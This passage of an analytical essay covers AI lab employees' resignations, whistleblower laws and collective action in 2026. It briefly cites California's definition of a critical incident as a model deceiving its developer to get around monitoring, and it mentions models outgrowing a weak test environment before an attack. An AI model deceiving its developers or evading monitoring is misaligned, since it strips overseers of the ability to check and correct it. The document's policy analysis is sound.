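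Zeal for the mission can have the same effect. NDTV's *"AI Could Kill All Humans", Then Why Race To Build It* reports that Dario Amodei puts the chance of things going very badly at 10–25%, but also expects AI to help end poverty and disease. Someone who expects these benefits may think each month of delay causes avoidable deaths. NDTV also describes the view that researchers can't learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it. People can use this view to justify almost any next step, though it has some merit, since tests on weak models may miss faults that appear only in strong ones.

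Shares in the company are a less noble motive. Suppose an employee would pay $10,000 to remove one percentage point of accident risk and owns $2m of shares. If the delay needed to remove it lowers the share price by 1%, she loses $20,000 and has a financial reason to oppose it. (Illustration, not an estimate.)

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, writes in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026) that he played down colleagues' warnings for a long time because he needed to believe that his life's work could do no harm. He changed course after ChatGPT appeared. People who love their work can deceive themselves this way even if they own no shares, so "rarely" seems too optimistic for frontier developers in 2026.

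### What followed the resignations of 2026

Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, shared his resignation letter on 9 February. He warned that "the world is in peril", mentioned bioterrorism among other dangers, and said the safety team constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most, according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026). He left to pursue poetry. Later that month, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, which Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* describes as a core safety commitment. His resignation did not prevent this change, though there is no evidence that it caused it.

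Two days after Sharma's letter, Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI with an essay in *The New York Times*. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that she had "deep reservations" about the company's advertising strategy and about ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users. Her objection was narrower than Sharma's, since it was to a source of revenue. It is hard to point to any policy that changed because of either resignation.

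Coxon's resignation on 8 September drew far more attention. Coxon, 27, had spent three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate given the competitive pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not be making such decisions alone. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but expected that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners.

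Coxon also gave up money, because he left Anthropic after four months and employees had to stay for six before they fully owned any of their shares. This makes it harder to dismiss his warning as an advertisement for how powerful Anthropic's models are. He still held shares in OpenAI, but he had criticised both companies.

Coxon's main post had more than 115 million views within about a day. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The public therefore also learned the views of a senior employee who was staying. Neither company commented immediately, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani,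 2026).

Staff at several companies took the opportunity to press for change. The Irish Times reports that some urged top executives to pause development, and that one Anthropic employee said Coxon had taken "the group chat public". Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said AI companies needed to slow down. Within four days, Altman had offered to slow down and Amodei had published his essay.

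The timing suggests that Coxon had some influence, but other causes were already at work. The attack on Hugging Face in July had alarmed researchers and started them discussing what to do. Anthropic had announced its security measures eight days before Coxon left, and Amodei may have been preparing his essay for longer than four days. Coxon also had less to do with legislation than the timing might suggest. Fortune (2026) quotes Senator Bernie Sanders agreeing with him and promising a bill soon, so the bill may well have been in preparation already. Coxon probably hastened public statements by executives and politicians, but the evidence that he raised anyone's safety budget is much weaker.

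David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced his resignation in *The Atlantic* in early October. He argued that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" and that this no longer worked for systems as capable as the ones it was building. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear plants, where layers of backup prevent a single human mistake from becoming a disaster.

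OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. It did not announce a new measure in response to Robinson. It had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra earlier that week because of its own tests. When it signed agreements with outside evaluators in November, it was acting on promises made in September. Robinson's criticisms may have made those promises harder to abandon, though nobody outside the company can tell.

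Employees who leave can also keep working on safety. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join the evaluator METR. He argues that the public needs independent checks because a company could lose control of its systems without outsiders knowing. Former employees know where to look for problems, so an evaluator that hires a company's safety researcher may become a better-informed critic of that company.

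### Whether to leave or stay

Bengio urges people who put safety first to leave frontier developers. He argues that safety work at these companies is not slowing a dangerous race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He accepts that there are real reasons to stay, particularly access to information and resources that outsiders lack. He is also recruiting these people for his non-profit, LawZero, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He therefore has an interest in their leaving, but some of them would have a useful job to go to.

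Alexander (2026) takes the other side in *Against SURA*, a LessWrong post. SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the view that companies concerned about AI should stop on their own and that their concerned employees should quit. Alexander agrees that a global pause would be best, but if governments don't agree on one, he wants the more careful developers to pause together for as long as their lead over the others lasts and spend that time on safety research with very advanced models. That plan requires careful companies to be ahead and to have strong safety teams. He fears that if the people who care most resign, they will weaken this fallback while doing little or nothing to make a global pause more likely.

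His argument depends on what the companies would do with their lead. If managers would use it to work on safety, losing a good safety researcher could be harmful. But if they would use it to get further ahead, the researcher has helped to build a lead that makes nobody safer. Staff who stay so that the lead will be used for safety need some reason to think they could hold managers to that.

Hirschman warned that when leaving is easy, the people who care most about an organisation's failings may leave first, so the organisation loses those most likely to improve it. But he also discussed American officials who disagreed with the Vietnam War and did not resign. The worse a policy becomes, the easier it is for an insider to believe that staying is a public service, because there is more damage to prevent. An AI researcher could reason the same way until resigning would no longer make a difference.

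Some people in the debate proposed a middle course: the employee stays, openly refuses harmful work and lets the company decide whether to fire them. Firing a respected researcher for refusing on moral grounds could embarrass the company and unsettle colleagues. But the company could avoid the embarrassment by giving the person an unimportant job and waiting. Outsiders can also verify a resignation much more easily than whether somebody is refusing the right tasks. Secretly and deliberately doing the work badly is a worse idea, because hidden faults can cause the accidents the employee wanted to prevent, and managers who discovered it would distrust honest objectors.

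The effect of a public resignation also depends on its novelty. Coxon was one of the first people to leave Anthropic over safety, and the fifth or tenth may get much less attention, especially without a new fact or a specific demand. Departing employees also face legal limits on what they can reveal. Staff can put pressure on a company together as well as alone, and an employee who resigns alone without explaining why gives up the most influence for the least effect.

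Whether an employee should leave or stay therefore depends on the job. People who mainly make models more capable have the stronger case for leaving, because leaving slows the work they object to. Safety staff have a stronger case for staying if they can name a release they delayed or a fault they got fixed in the past year. If they can't, they may be improving the company's reputation without changing what it does.

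It helps to decide in advance what would change one's mind. A researcher could write down that she will leave if the company releases a model before her team finishes its tests, or if it refuses twice to fund a particular safeguard. She could give the note to a friend outside the industry who owns no shares in the company and would remember it.

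## Protecting employees who warn

AI companies keep so much private that an employee may be the only possible source of a warning. But employees who see a danger may say nothing, because they could lose their jobs, their shares or their chances of working at other AI companies. Whistleblower laws try to reduce these risks for people who report danger or wrongdoing in their organisation to someone able to act on it, such as a manager, a director or a government official.

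### Dangers that break no law

The United States has no single law that protects every employee who warns about safety. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that protection for private-sector employees generally depends on the kind of wrongdoing they report, and that warnings about AI safety mostly fall outside the protected categories. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger", but only from government employees. Most state laws protect only reports of illegal acts, though New York's also covers some other reports.

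Suppose an OpenAI engineer had realised before July 2026 that the company's test environment was too weak to contain its models, and had told a federal agency. She might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. But she might not have been able to name a law that OpenAI was breaking, and Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether the law would have protected her if the company had fired her.

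This gap is widest where there is the least regulation. When California required large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, breaking those frameworks became an illegal act that employees could report.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, resigned in the spring of 2024. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, and the news site Vox reported that the agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. People who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, although his equity was worth nearly $2m.

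Vox published the story on 17 May. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should not have been in the documents and that he was embarrassed not to have known about it. Vox then published company documents that contained such clauses and that senior managers, including Altman, had signed. Within a week of the first story, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the ban on criticism. Kokotajlo kept his equity. Sayidali and colleagues credit media coverage for the reversal, since the law offered Kokotajlo little help.

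Altman may well have been right that the company never carried out the threat. But the threat could still have silenced the people who signed, and nobody can know how many warnings it prevented.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

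1. Not to make or enforce agreements that ban criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
2. To set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
3. To support open criticism, including in public, as long as it protects trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

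The fourth request goes furthest, because it covers confidential information. The signatories accepted one limit, that employees should first use an anonymous process once an adequate one exists. All four depend on the companies' goodwill, and a company's promises are easier to withdraw than legal protections.

### What three laws would protect

California's SB 53 includes whistleblower protections alongside its disclosure rules. In the European Union, a 2019 directive protects people who report breaches of many EU laws, and since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act. In the U.S. Senate, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* is still a bill. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats.

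| | California's SB 53 | EU directive | US bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees, but only risk staff if no law was broken | Current and former workers, contractors, shareholders and job applicants | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they may report | Breaches of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Actual or very likely breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law, failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or weak security around advanced AI |
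| To whom | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | The company, the authorities and, in some cases, the public | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, some colleagues |
| Belief required | Reasonable cause | Reasonable grounds | Reasonable belief |
| Who must prove the reason for a dismissal | The company, once the employee shows that the report contributed | The company, once the worker shows a report and some harm | The company, once the employee shows that the report contributed |
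| Remedies | Court orders and legal fees | Compensation and other remedies under national law | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees |
| Anonymous channel inside the company | Required of large developers | Left to national law | Not required |
| Cash rewards | None | None | None |
| Contracts that forbid protected reports | Banned | Not enforceable | Not enforceable |

The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California's law protects any employee who reports a violation of it. But if an employee reports a catastrophic risk that involves no violation, the law protects them only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It is unclear which jobs qualify. One type of critical safety incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe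 materially more likely. An engineer who notices such deception while repairing a server may not be protected, though a researcher who studies it probably is.

Late amendments to the California bill removed its protection for contractors shortly before it passed, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Critics complained that these amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards, as Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Excluding contractors matters more now that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Even the federal bill might not protect all of these evaluators, because it defines an employer as someone who pays for the person's work. An evaluator who takes no money from a developer is more independent, but may have less protection if the developer retaliates.

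SB 53 also sets a high bar for danger. Its whistleblower provisions, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025), require a foreseeable and material risk that meets the law's threshold of 50 people or $1bn. The engineer worried about OpenAI's test environment would have struggled to show that. The federal bill would serve her better because it would cover dangers that are substantial and specific but not catastrophic. Luskin points out in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that she would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law.

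The federal wording, however, protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger. If an employee reported a danger as soon as she found it, the company could argue that she wasn't protected because it had not yet had time to respond. Congress could fix this by protecting reports of the danger itself.

The EU deals indirectly with dangers that would otherwise be lawful. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring one may be a breach that an employee can report. The European Commission's AI Office has taken anonymous reports through an online tool since November 2025. But many employees of frontier developers work in the United States, and a European court probably could not help an engineer fired in San Francisco.

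Neither American text protects people who take their concerns to the press or the public, so the federal bill would have helped Kokotajlo less than its supporters might expect. It would have let him speak to regulators and Congress regardless of any contract he had signed. But he wanted to be free to warn the public, and OpenAI threatened his equity because he refused to promise silence, not because he had reported anything to an official. The EU directive does protect public disclosure if the authorities fail to act in time or if the danger to the public is imminent.

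An employee with a good case can also lose it by missing a deadline. Under the federal bill, she must first complain to the Labor Department, and she can sue only after waiting 180 days without a final decision. The complaint follows the procedure in the law that protects airline workers, which allows only 90 days to file. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the bill as giving whistleblowers six years to file a claim, but that limit applies to lawsuits. An employee who relied on the six-year figure could miss the 90-day deadline and lose her claim.

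### The bill in Congress

Grassley's bill has drawn broad support but made little progress. It went to the Senate's health and labour committee, and 22 groups wrote to the chairman in support of it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

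In late September, Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent. Any single senator can block a bill under this procedure, as CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans* explains in its coverage of an energy bill. The attempt failed, and Legal 500 described the whistleblower bill as still pending on 5 November.

By early December there was no report that the protections had passed, either alone or as part of the defence bill. The defence bill was still unsettled in November, when lawmakers were trying to add restrictions on chip exports to it, according to Lau and colleagues. If Congress does not pass the protections before its term ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce them. The change of majority will not necessarily hurt the protections' chances, since half of their original sponsors are Democrats.

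The House has also been slow. In June, Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte included whistleblower protections in a draft law, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. They then split most of the draft into 11 smaller bills, none of which had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

A Utah bill would have given AI whistleblowers the right to sue. It cleared a House committee without opposition but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The White House objected to the whole bill, which also contained safety and child protection rules, so it may not oppose protecting whistleblowers.

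### When the reason for a dismissal is disputed

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive. Sayidali and colleagues, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, write that this happened within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The product was "adult mode", according to the *Journal*'s headline. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, and that her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised. She denies the allegation of discrimination.

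The public evidence does not settle which account is right. The timing is suspicious, but managers who raise concerns can also lose their jobs for other reasons. Suppose 100 managers at various companies object to a product, and six lose their jobs soon afterwards. If four of the six would have lost them anyway, timing alone gives only a one-in-three chance that any particular dismissal was retaliation. (Illustration, not an estimate.)

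If an employee had to prove that retaliation was the most likely explanation, she would lose such a case without more evidence. The company holds most of that evidence, including private messages between managers and records of how it treated other people accused of the same thing. It also matters whether the company began investigating her before or after she objected.

The federal bill would make these cases easier for employees to win. An employee would have to show only that her report contributed to her dismissal. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. SB 53 uses a similar test, but it probably would not have covered the concerns in this case, because they do not appear to involve a catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

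The burden of proof can matter as much as the size of the award. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 30% chance that a warning will cost her $1m in pay, and she is willing to bear an expected loss of $200,000 for the sake of her conscience. Without protection she expects to lose $300,000, so she keeps quiet. If a court would award double back pay and she thinks she would win with probability q, her expected loss is

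0.30 × ($1m − q × $2m)

If she expects to win half the time, the loss is zero and she speaks. If she expects to win only one case in ten, it is $240,000 and she stays silent, even though the law promises her twice what she lost. (Illustration, not an estimate.)

Retaliation is harder still to prove when the employee keeps her job. A manager can leave her out of meetings, give her dull work or reduce her next grant of shares. The federal bill covers threats, blacklisting and discrimination "in any other manner", which in principle includes such conduct. But she would have to show that she would have received better work or more shares if she had kept quiet.

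### Channels inside the companies

Most employees would probably rather have a manager fix a problem than report their company to the government. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53*, large developers must let risk staff report anonymously inside the company when the staff believe in good faith that there is a catastrophic danger or a violation. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and send its officers and directors quarterly summaries, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). If the report accuses an officer or director, the company need not send that person the summary, as Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* explains.

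Some companies had channels for raising concerns before the law required them. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, a few months after the dispute over its exit agreements, and offers a hotline that accepts anonymous calls. Anthropic's safety policy from the same month let staff report violations of the policy anonymously to the executive in charge of it. Anthropic also promised that no non-disparagement clause would stop people from raising safety concerns in public or from revealing that the clause existed. This promise came close to meeting the Right to Warn letter's first request, although Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

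Little has been published about how employees use these channels, and the quarterly summaries under SB 53 go to directors, not the public. A company could safely publish how many reports it received, how many were anonymous, how long it took to answer them and how many led to a change. Receiving few reports would not necessarily be a good sign. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied more than a million internal reports at 936 listed American companies. Companies whose employees used the system more, by one standard deviation, had fewer pending lawsuits and paid about 20% less in settlements over the next three years. Better-run companies may attract more reports, so the reporting may not have caused the difference.

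Anonymity protects employees less in a small team. If only five people saw a test's results, a manager who reads an anonymous complaint about the test can guess who wrote it. A company can reduce this problem by sending reports first to a director or an outside firm that removes identifying details before managers see the reports.

### What research on fraud can teach

Most research on whistleblowing concerns fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who first revealed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Among the frauds revealed by employees or outsiders, employees accounted for 17%, more than auditors (10%) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (7%), which regulates financial markets.

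Employees who spoke up often suffered for it. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, the person said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly.

Financial rewards appeared to encourage employees to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers, usually 15% to 30%. These rewards matter most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% elsewhere. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so this comparison alone does not prove that rewards caused the gap.

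Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos tested rewards more directly in *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021). They used court decisions that changed how much whistleblowers could expect to gain under the False Claims Act in only some parts of the United States. Where the incentives grew, people filed more cases, the government investigated them for longer, and a larger share ended in a settlement. The larger share of settlements suggests that the rewards did not mainly attract people with worthless claims.

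The finding that employees know things that official watchdogs miss probably applies to AI too, because the same secrecy exists there. The findings on rewards apply less well, because fraud leaves false accounts and a sum of money to recover, while a warning that prevents an AI accident leaves neither. A reward could be a share of a fine, but SB 53 limits fines to $1m per violation. At the 10% to 30% that the Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers, a $1m fine would yield a reward of $100,000 to $300,000, far less than Kokotajlo put at risk. A fixed payment from a public fund would avoid this problem, provided somebody independent could judge whether the warning was sound.

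Securities law may already help some AI employees. Since Anthropic's shares began trading in November, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has protected its staff if they report suspected fraud against shareholders. The law could protect an engineer who reported that the company had misled investors about its safety tests, but not one who reported a dangerous practice that the company had described accurately.

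### Secrets, false alarms and bad faith

Companies have good reason to fear leaks, since a report might reveal how to train a better model or how to bypass a safeguard that stops a model from helping people make weapons. Both American texts partly address this concern by protecting reports to officials and managers, who can keep them confidential. An employee can also describe the danger in general terms, then provide the technical details in a secure setting. This works only if the agency receiving the report has such a setting and staff who can understand the details.

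Trade secret law creates another difficulty. A 2016 federal law lets people give trade secrets to an official in confidence, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The AI whistleblower bill protects only "lawful" acts, so a company could argue that neither the 2016 law nor the bill would protect an employee who revealed a trade secret to warn of a danger that breaks no law. Congress could close this gap by extending the 2016 law to warnings of substantial danger.

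Some warnings will be mistaken, but one correct warning can be worth the cost of investigating many mistaken ones. Suppose an employee convinces the imaginary company's managers that the starting risk is 10%, not 5%, so they raise safety investment from $41m to $110m. After subtracting the extra spending, society gains about $264m. If each investigation costs $200,000, society benefits as long as at least one report in 1,300 is this useful. The company gains only about $31m, so it benefits only if at least one in 150 is. These figures are illustrative, not estimates. A company may therefore sincerely conclude that its internal channel produces too many false alarms when the public would want it to keep investigating reports. This is a strong reason to let employees go to a regulator as well.

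An employee who expects to be fired for poor work could make a report to protect herself. Protection that requires a reasonable belief in the danger doesn't cover invented ones, and the EU directive requires penalties for knowingly false reports. A company can still dismiss her for poor work if it has good records of the problem from before her report. Some managers will keep a bad employee to avoid a lawsuit, but that seems much less harmful than losing a warning about a serious accident.

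## Acting together as employees

Even if an employee can report a danger without retaliation, managers can still go ahead. Managers find it harder to overrule many employees at once, because they can't easily punish or replace them all. Employees of rival companies can also coordinate, which may let them slow a race that their employers feel unable to leave.

### What numbers add

The engineer in the whistleblower example would lose $1m in pay if her company fired her, and she would accept an expected loss of $200,000 to follow her conscience. Suppose the company will fire exactly three people who sign a petition, as a warning to the rest. If she is one of ten signatories, she has a 30% chance of losing her job, so she won't sign. She will sign if there are at least 15 signatories, because the chance is then at most 20%. These figures are illustrative, not estimates. But if everyone waits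 for 14 other people to sign, nobody will. Organisers can avoid this by collecting names in confidence and delivering the petition only once enough people have joined.

Threats to resign also work better when several employees make them together. A researcher whose departure would cost the imaginary company $20m could get it to raise its safety investment from $110m to $180m. She could not get the adequate $230m, because that would leave the company about $50m worse off, so it would rather lose her. Three such researchers together could get the $230m, since losing them would cost $60m. The loss might be larger still if all three worked on the same system and nobody else could train their replacements.

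Employees of competing companies could also change the companies' incentives to cut safety investment. In the earlier example, each company gained about $39m by cutting its safety investment from $110m to $41m, whatever the other did. If the cut drove away two researchers worth $20m each to the company, the $40m loss would outweigh that gain at either company. (These figures are illustrative, not estimates.) Employees may also notice such a cut long before an outsider does.

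### From petitions to unions

An internal petition is the least risky way for employees to act together. Managers can agree to it without seeming to yield to public pressure, but they can also ignore it without anyone outside noticing. An open letter reaches customers, politicians and possible recruits. Any future employer can also see who signed, which may be why some people leave their names off. AI staff published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, and an unofficial copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) had 867 named signatories and 267 anonymous ones.

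In a coordinated refusal, colleagues all agree not to do a particular task, so a manager can't just reassign it. In 2018, nine Google engineers refused to build a security feature that would have helped the company compete for sensitive military contracts, and Google postponed it. A walkout involves more people and costs them some pay. That November, about 20,000 Google workers walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment. Within about a week, Google stopped forcing employees to take individual harassment claims to private arbitration. Two of the organisers later accused Google of retaliating against them, which it denied.

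A union takes the most work to build, but it can keep up pressure on a company after the news coverage ends. Silicon Valley's white-collar workers have mostly stayed out of unions, according to KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026). The Alphabet Workers Union, which Google employees and contractors founded in 2021, has never represented a majority of the workforce, so the company does not have to bargain with it. Unions may attract more interest now that well-paid engineers have less job security. *The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025) describes mass layoffs and algorithmic surveillance at every level of the industry, from engineers to gig workers.

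### What US labour law protects

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects concerted activity, which means joint action by two or more employees over their working conditions, whether or not they have a union. In 1962, the Supreme Court held that an employer could not fire seven machinists for walking out of an unheated workshop on a bitterly cold day. An employer that fires employees for concerted activity must offer them their jobs back and make up the lost pay, but it pays no fine. Employees have six months to file a charge.

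Supervisors have no such protection. The Act defines them broadly, as people who use their own judgement to hire, discipline or direct others. Managers who help to set company policy are also unprotected. These exclusions probably cover many of the people with the most influence, such as the chief scientists and heads of safety who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Whether a "team lead" is protected depends on how much authority the person really has. The Act also does little for Google DeepMind's staff in London.

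The Act's protection also depends on what employees demand. In 2004, the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the Act, ruled against two nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in their nursing home. It held that the Act did not protect them because they had acted for the patients, not for themselves or their colleagues. An AI researcher who complains about risks to the public is in a similar position. Public criticism of an employer's product is also risky. In 1953, the Supreme Court let a television station fire technicians who had handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of its programmes but did not mention their pay dispute.

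Employees can also lose legal protection because of how they protest. They can generally strike over working conditions, but if they stay at work, draw their pay and refuse only part of the job, the employer can usually fire them. A coordinated refusal may therefore be legally riskier than a walkout, even if it is less disruptive.

### Whether scarce researchers need the law

Scott Alexander, who opposes mass resignations, argued on his blog Astral Codex Ten in November 2026 that AI researchers could act together without much help from the law. A warehouse can replace its strikers, but a company that depends on a few dozen researchers will want to negotiate even if no law forces it to. Researchers who strike over something unrelated to their working conditions lose only their legal protection against being fired, and the company would be reluctant to fire them anyway.

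The pay of top researchers supports this. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for staff in 2025 raised the largest pay packages to hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives had to prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep such people. Wiblin also thinks pressure from staff has achieved a lot for the modest effort involved, though he is campaigning for more of it.

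But few employees are that valuable, and even a company that couldn't manage without dozens of its researchers could manage without several. On 1 October, OpenAI fired three employees, saying that they had mishandled sensitive information and broken a "deep level of trust". Alexander writes that the accusations now seem to be false, and that the company probably wanted to make an example of somebody after a leak. The public evidence does not settle which account is right. Either way, researchers have to consider that they could be fired too. Being fired is worse for someone on an H-1B work visa, who generally has only 60 days to find another job or leave the country.

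Alexander describes the basic right to concerted activity correctly. Two employees could form an "OpenAI Research Council", and the company could not lawfully fire them simply for belonging to it. His suggested first demand, about the automation of AI research, is also a good one. Companies hope to automate this work, which threatens the researchers' own jobs, so the issue clearly concerns working conditions and may appeal to colleagues who don't fear a catastrophe. Safety team staffing and whistleblower protection could also reasonably count as working conditions. It is more doubtful that outside audits would count, unless employees can connect them to their own work.

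He is also wrong that companies may fire strikers once they have replaced them. People who strike over pay or conditions have a right to return as suitable jobs open up, even if the company has hired permanent replacements. He says that official recognition restricts a union's freedom to campaign on wider causes, but the more important limit is that the employer only has to bargain over pay, hours and working conditions.

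His most ambitious proposal is for employees to make the agreements their employers can't. Suppose OpenAI's managers order a switch to a "looped transformer", a design that sends data through the same layers repeatedly and is harder to monitor. OpenAI's researchers object, and the managers reply that Anthropic will build it first. The researchers then ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike if their company built one. If they would, neither company has to fear the other will get ahead, though Meta or DeepSeek still could.

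Alexander thinks negotiations between unions attract less antitrust scrutiny than negotiations between companies. That is true when the unions are pursuing their own interests as workers. In *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law does not reach a union that acts in its own interest and does not combine with non-labor groups. Four years later, in *Allen Bradley v. Local 3*, it denied the exemption to a New York union that had joined with manufacturers and contractors to keep rival products out of the city. An agreement to strike over staffing is therefore much safer legally than an agreement to delay a product, but it becomes dangerous if executives have encouraged it.

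Alexander concedes that his looped transformer plan may be only borderline legal, especially if it looked like a "nod-and-wink deal" between the two chief executives. He expects any penalty to be light, which seems too optimistic because antitrust law lets injured businesses claim three times their losses. The plan has a second legal problem, because researchers who refused that one task but carried on with the rest of their work could lose their protection under labour law. They would then have to rely on being hard to replace.

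### What employees have won

| Case | Demand | Numbers | Source of leverage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | Google should stop analysing drone footage for the Pentagon | More than 3,000 signatures, about a dozen resignations | Bad publicity, fear of losing staff | Google did not renew the contract |
| OpenAI letter, November 2023 | The board should reinstate Altman and resign | 738 of 770 employees | Job offers from Microsoft | Altman returned and most of the board left |
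| Letter on military AI, February 2026 | Google and OpenAI should keep limits like Anthropic's | Hundreds | Employees at two rivals acting together | No clear concession |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | The US government should help develop ways to slow AI | 1,134 at launch | Signatories' standing | OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support |
| Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, September 2026 | Companies should keep their safety commitments | Unknown | Scarce skills | None reported |

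Protests by Google's staff probably changed the company's mind about Project Maven. Google had defended the work and was competing for other military contracts, so it would most likely have carried on without them. JS Tan, an organiser interviewed in Smith's *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle*, credits the publicity that followed the employees' open letter. The contract was also small, reportedly worth about $9m at first, though some managers expected it to grow much larger.

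Google went further in June 2018 and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. Employees had won that promise, but Google removed it in February 2025. They also kept Google out of the Maven work, which other contractors took over. Tan says technology companies later grew tired of such campaigns and began to retaliate against people who joined them. In April 2024, Google fired about 50 people after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government.

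The largest show of employee power at an AI company was aimed at reinstating a chief executive, not at making AI safer. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Three days later, nearly all the staff signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to fire him, also signed. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

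The letter probably made a large difference, because the board had already appointed a replacement. But investors were also pressing for Altman's return, and employees risked unusually little by making the threat, since Microsoft had offered to hire them all. Staff also stood to lose money if the company collapsed, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at roughly $86bn. Employees can use their power to weaken a check on a company as well as to strengthen one. The directors had a duty to OpenAI's charitable mission, not to its investors, though they never gave staff enough evidence to judge their decision. The superalignment team's shortage of computing power reportedly grew worse afterwards.

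The February 2026 letter grew out of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that Google and OpenAI were said to be negotiating for the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. The signatories accused the government of playing the companies against each other and wrote that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand". Within days, OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The letter may have changed little, though, because Altman had already expressed support for such limits. Curi reports that researchers at Anthropic also complicated their company's later attempts to make a deal.

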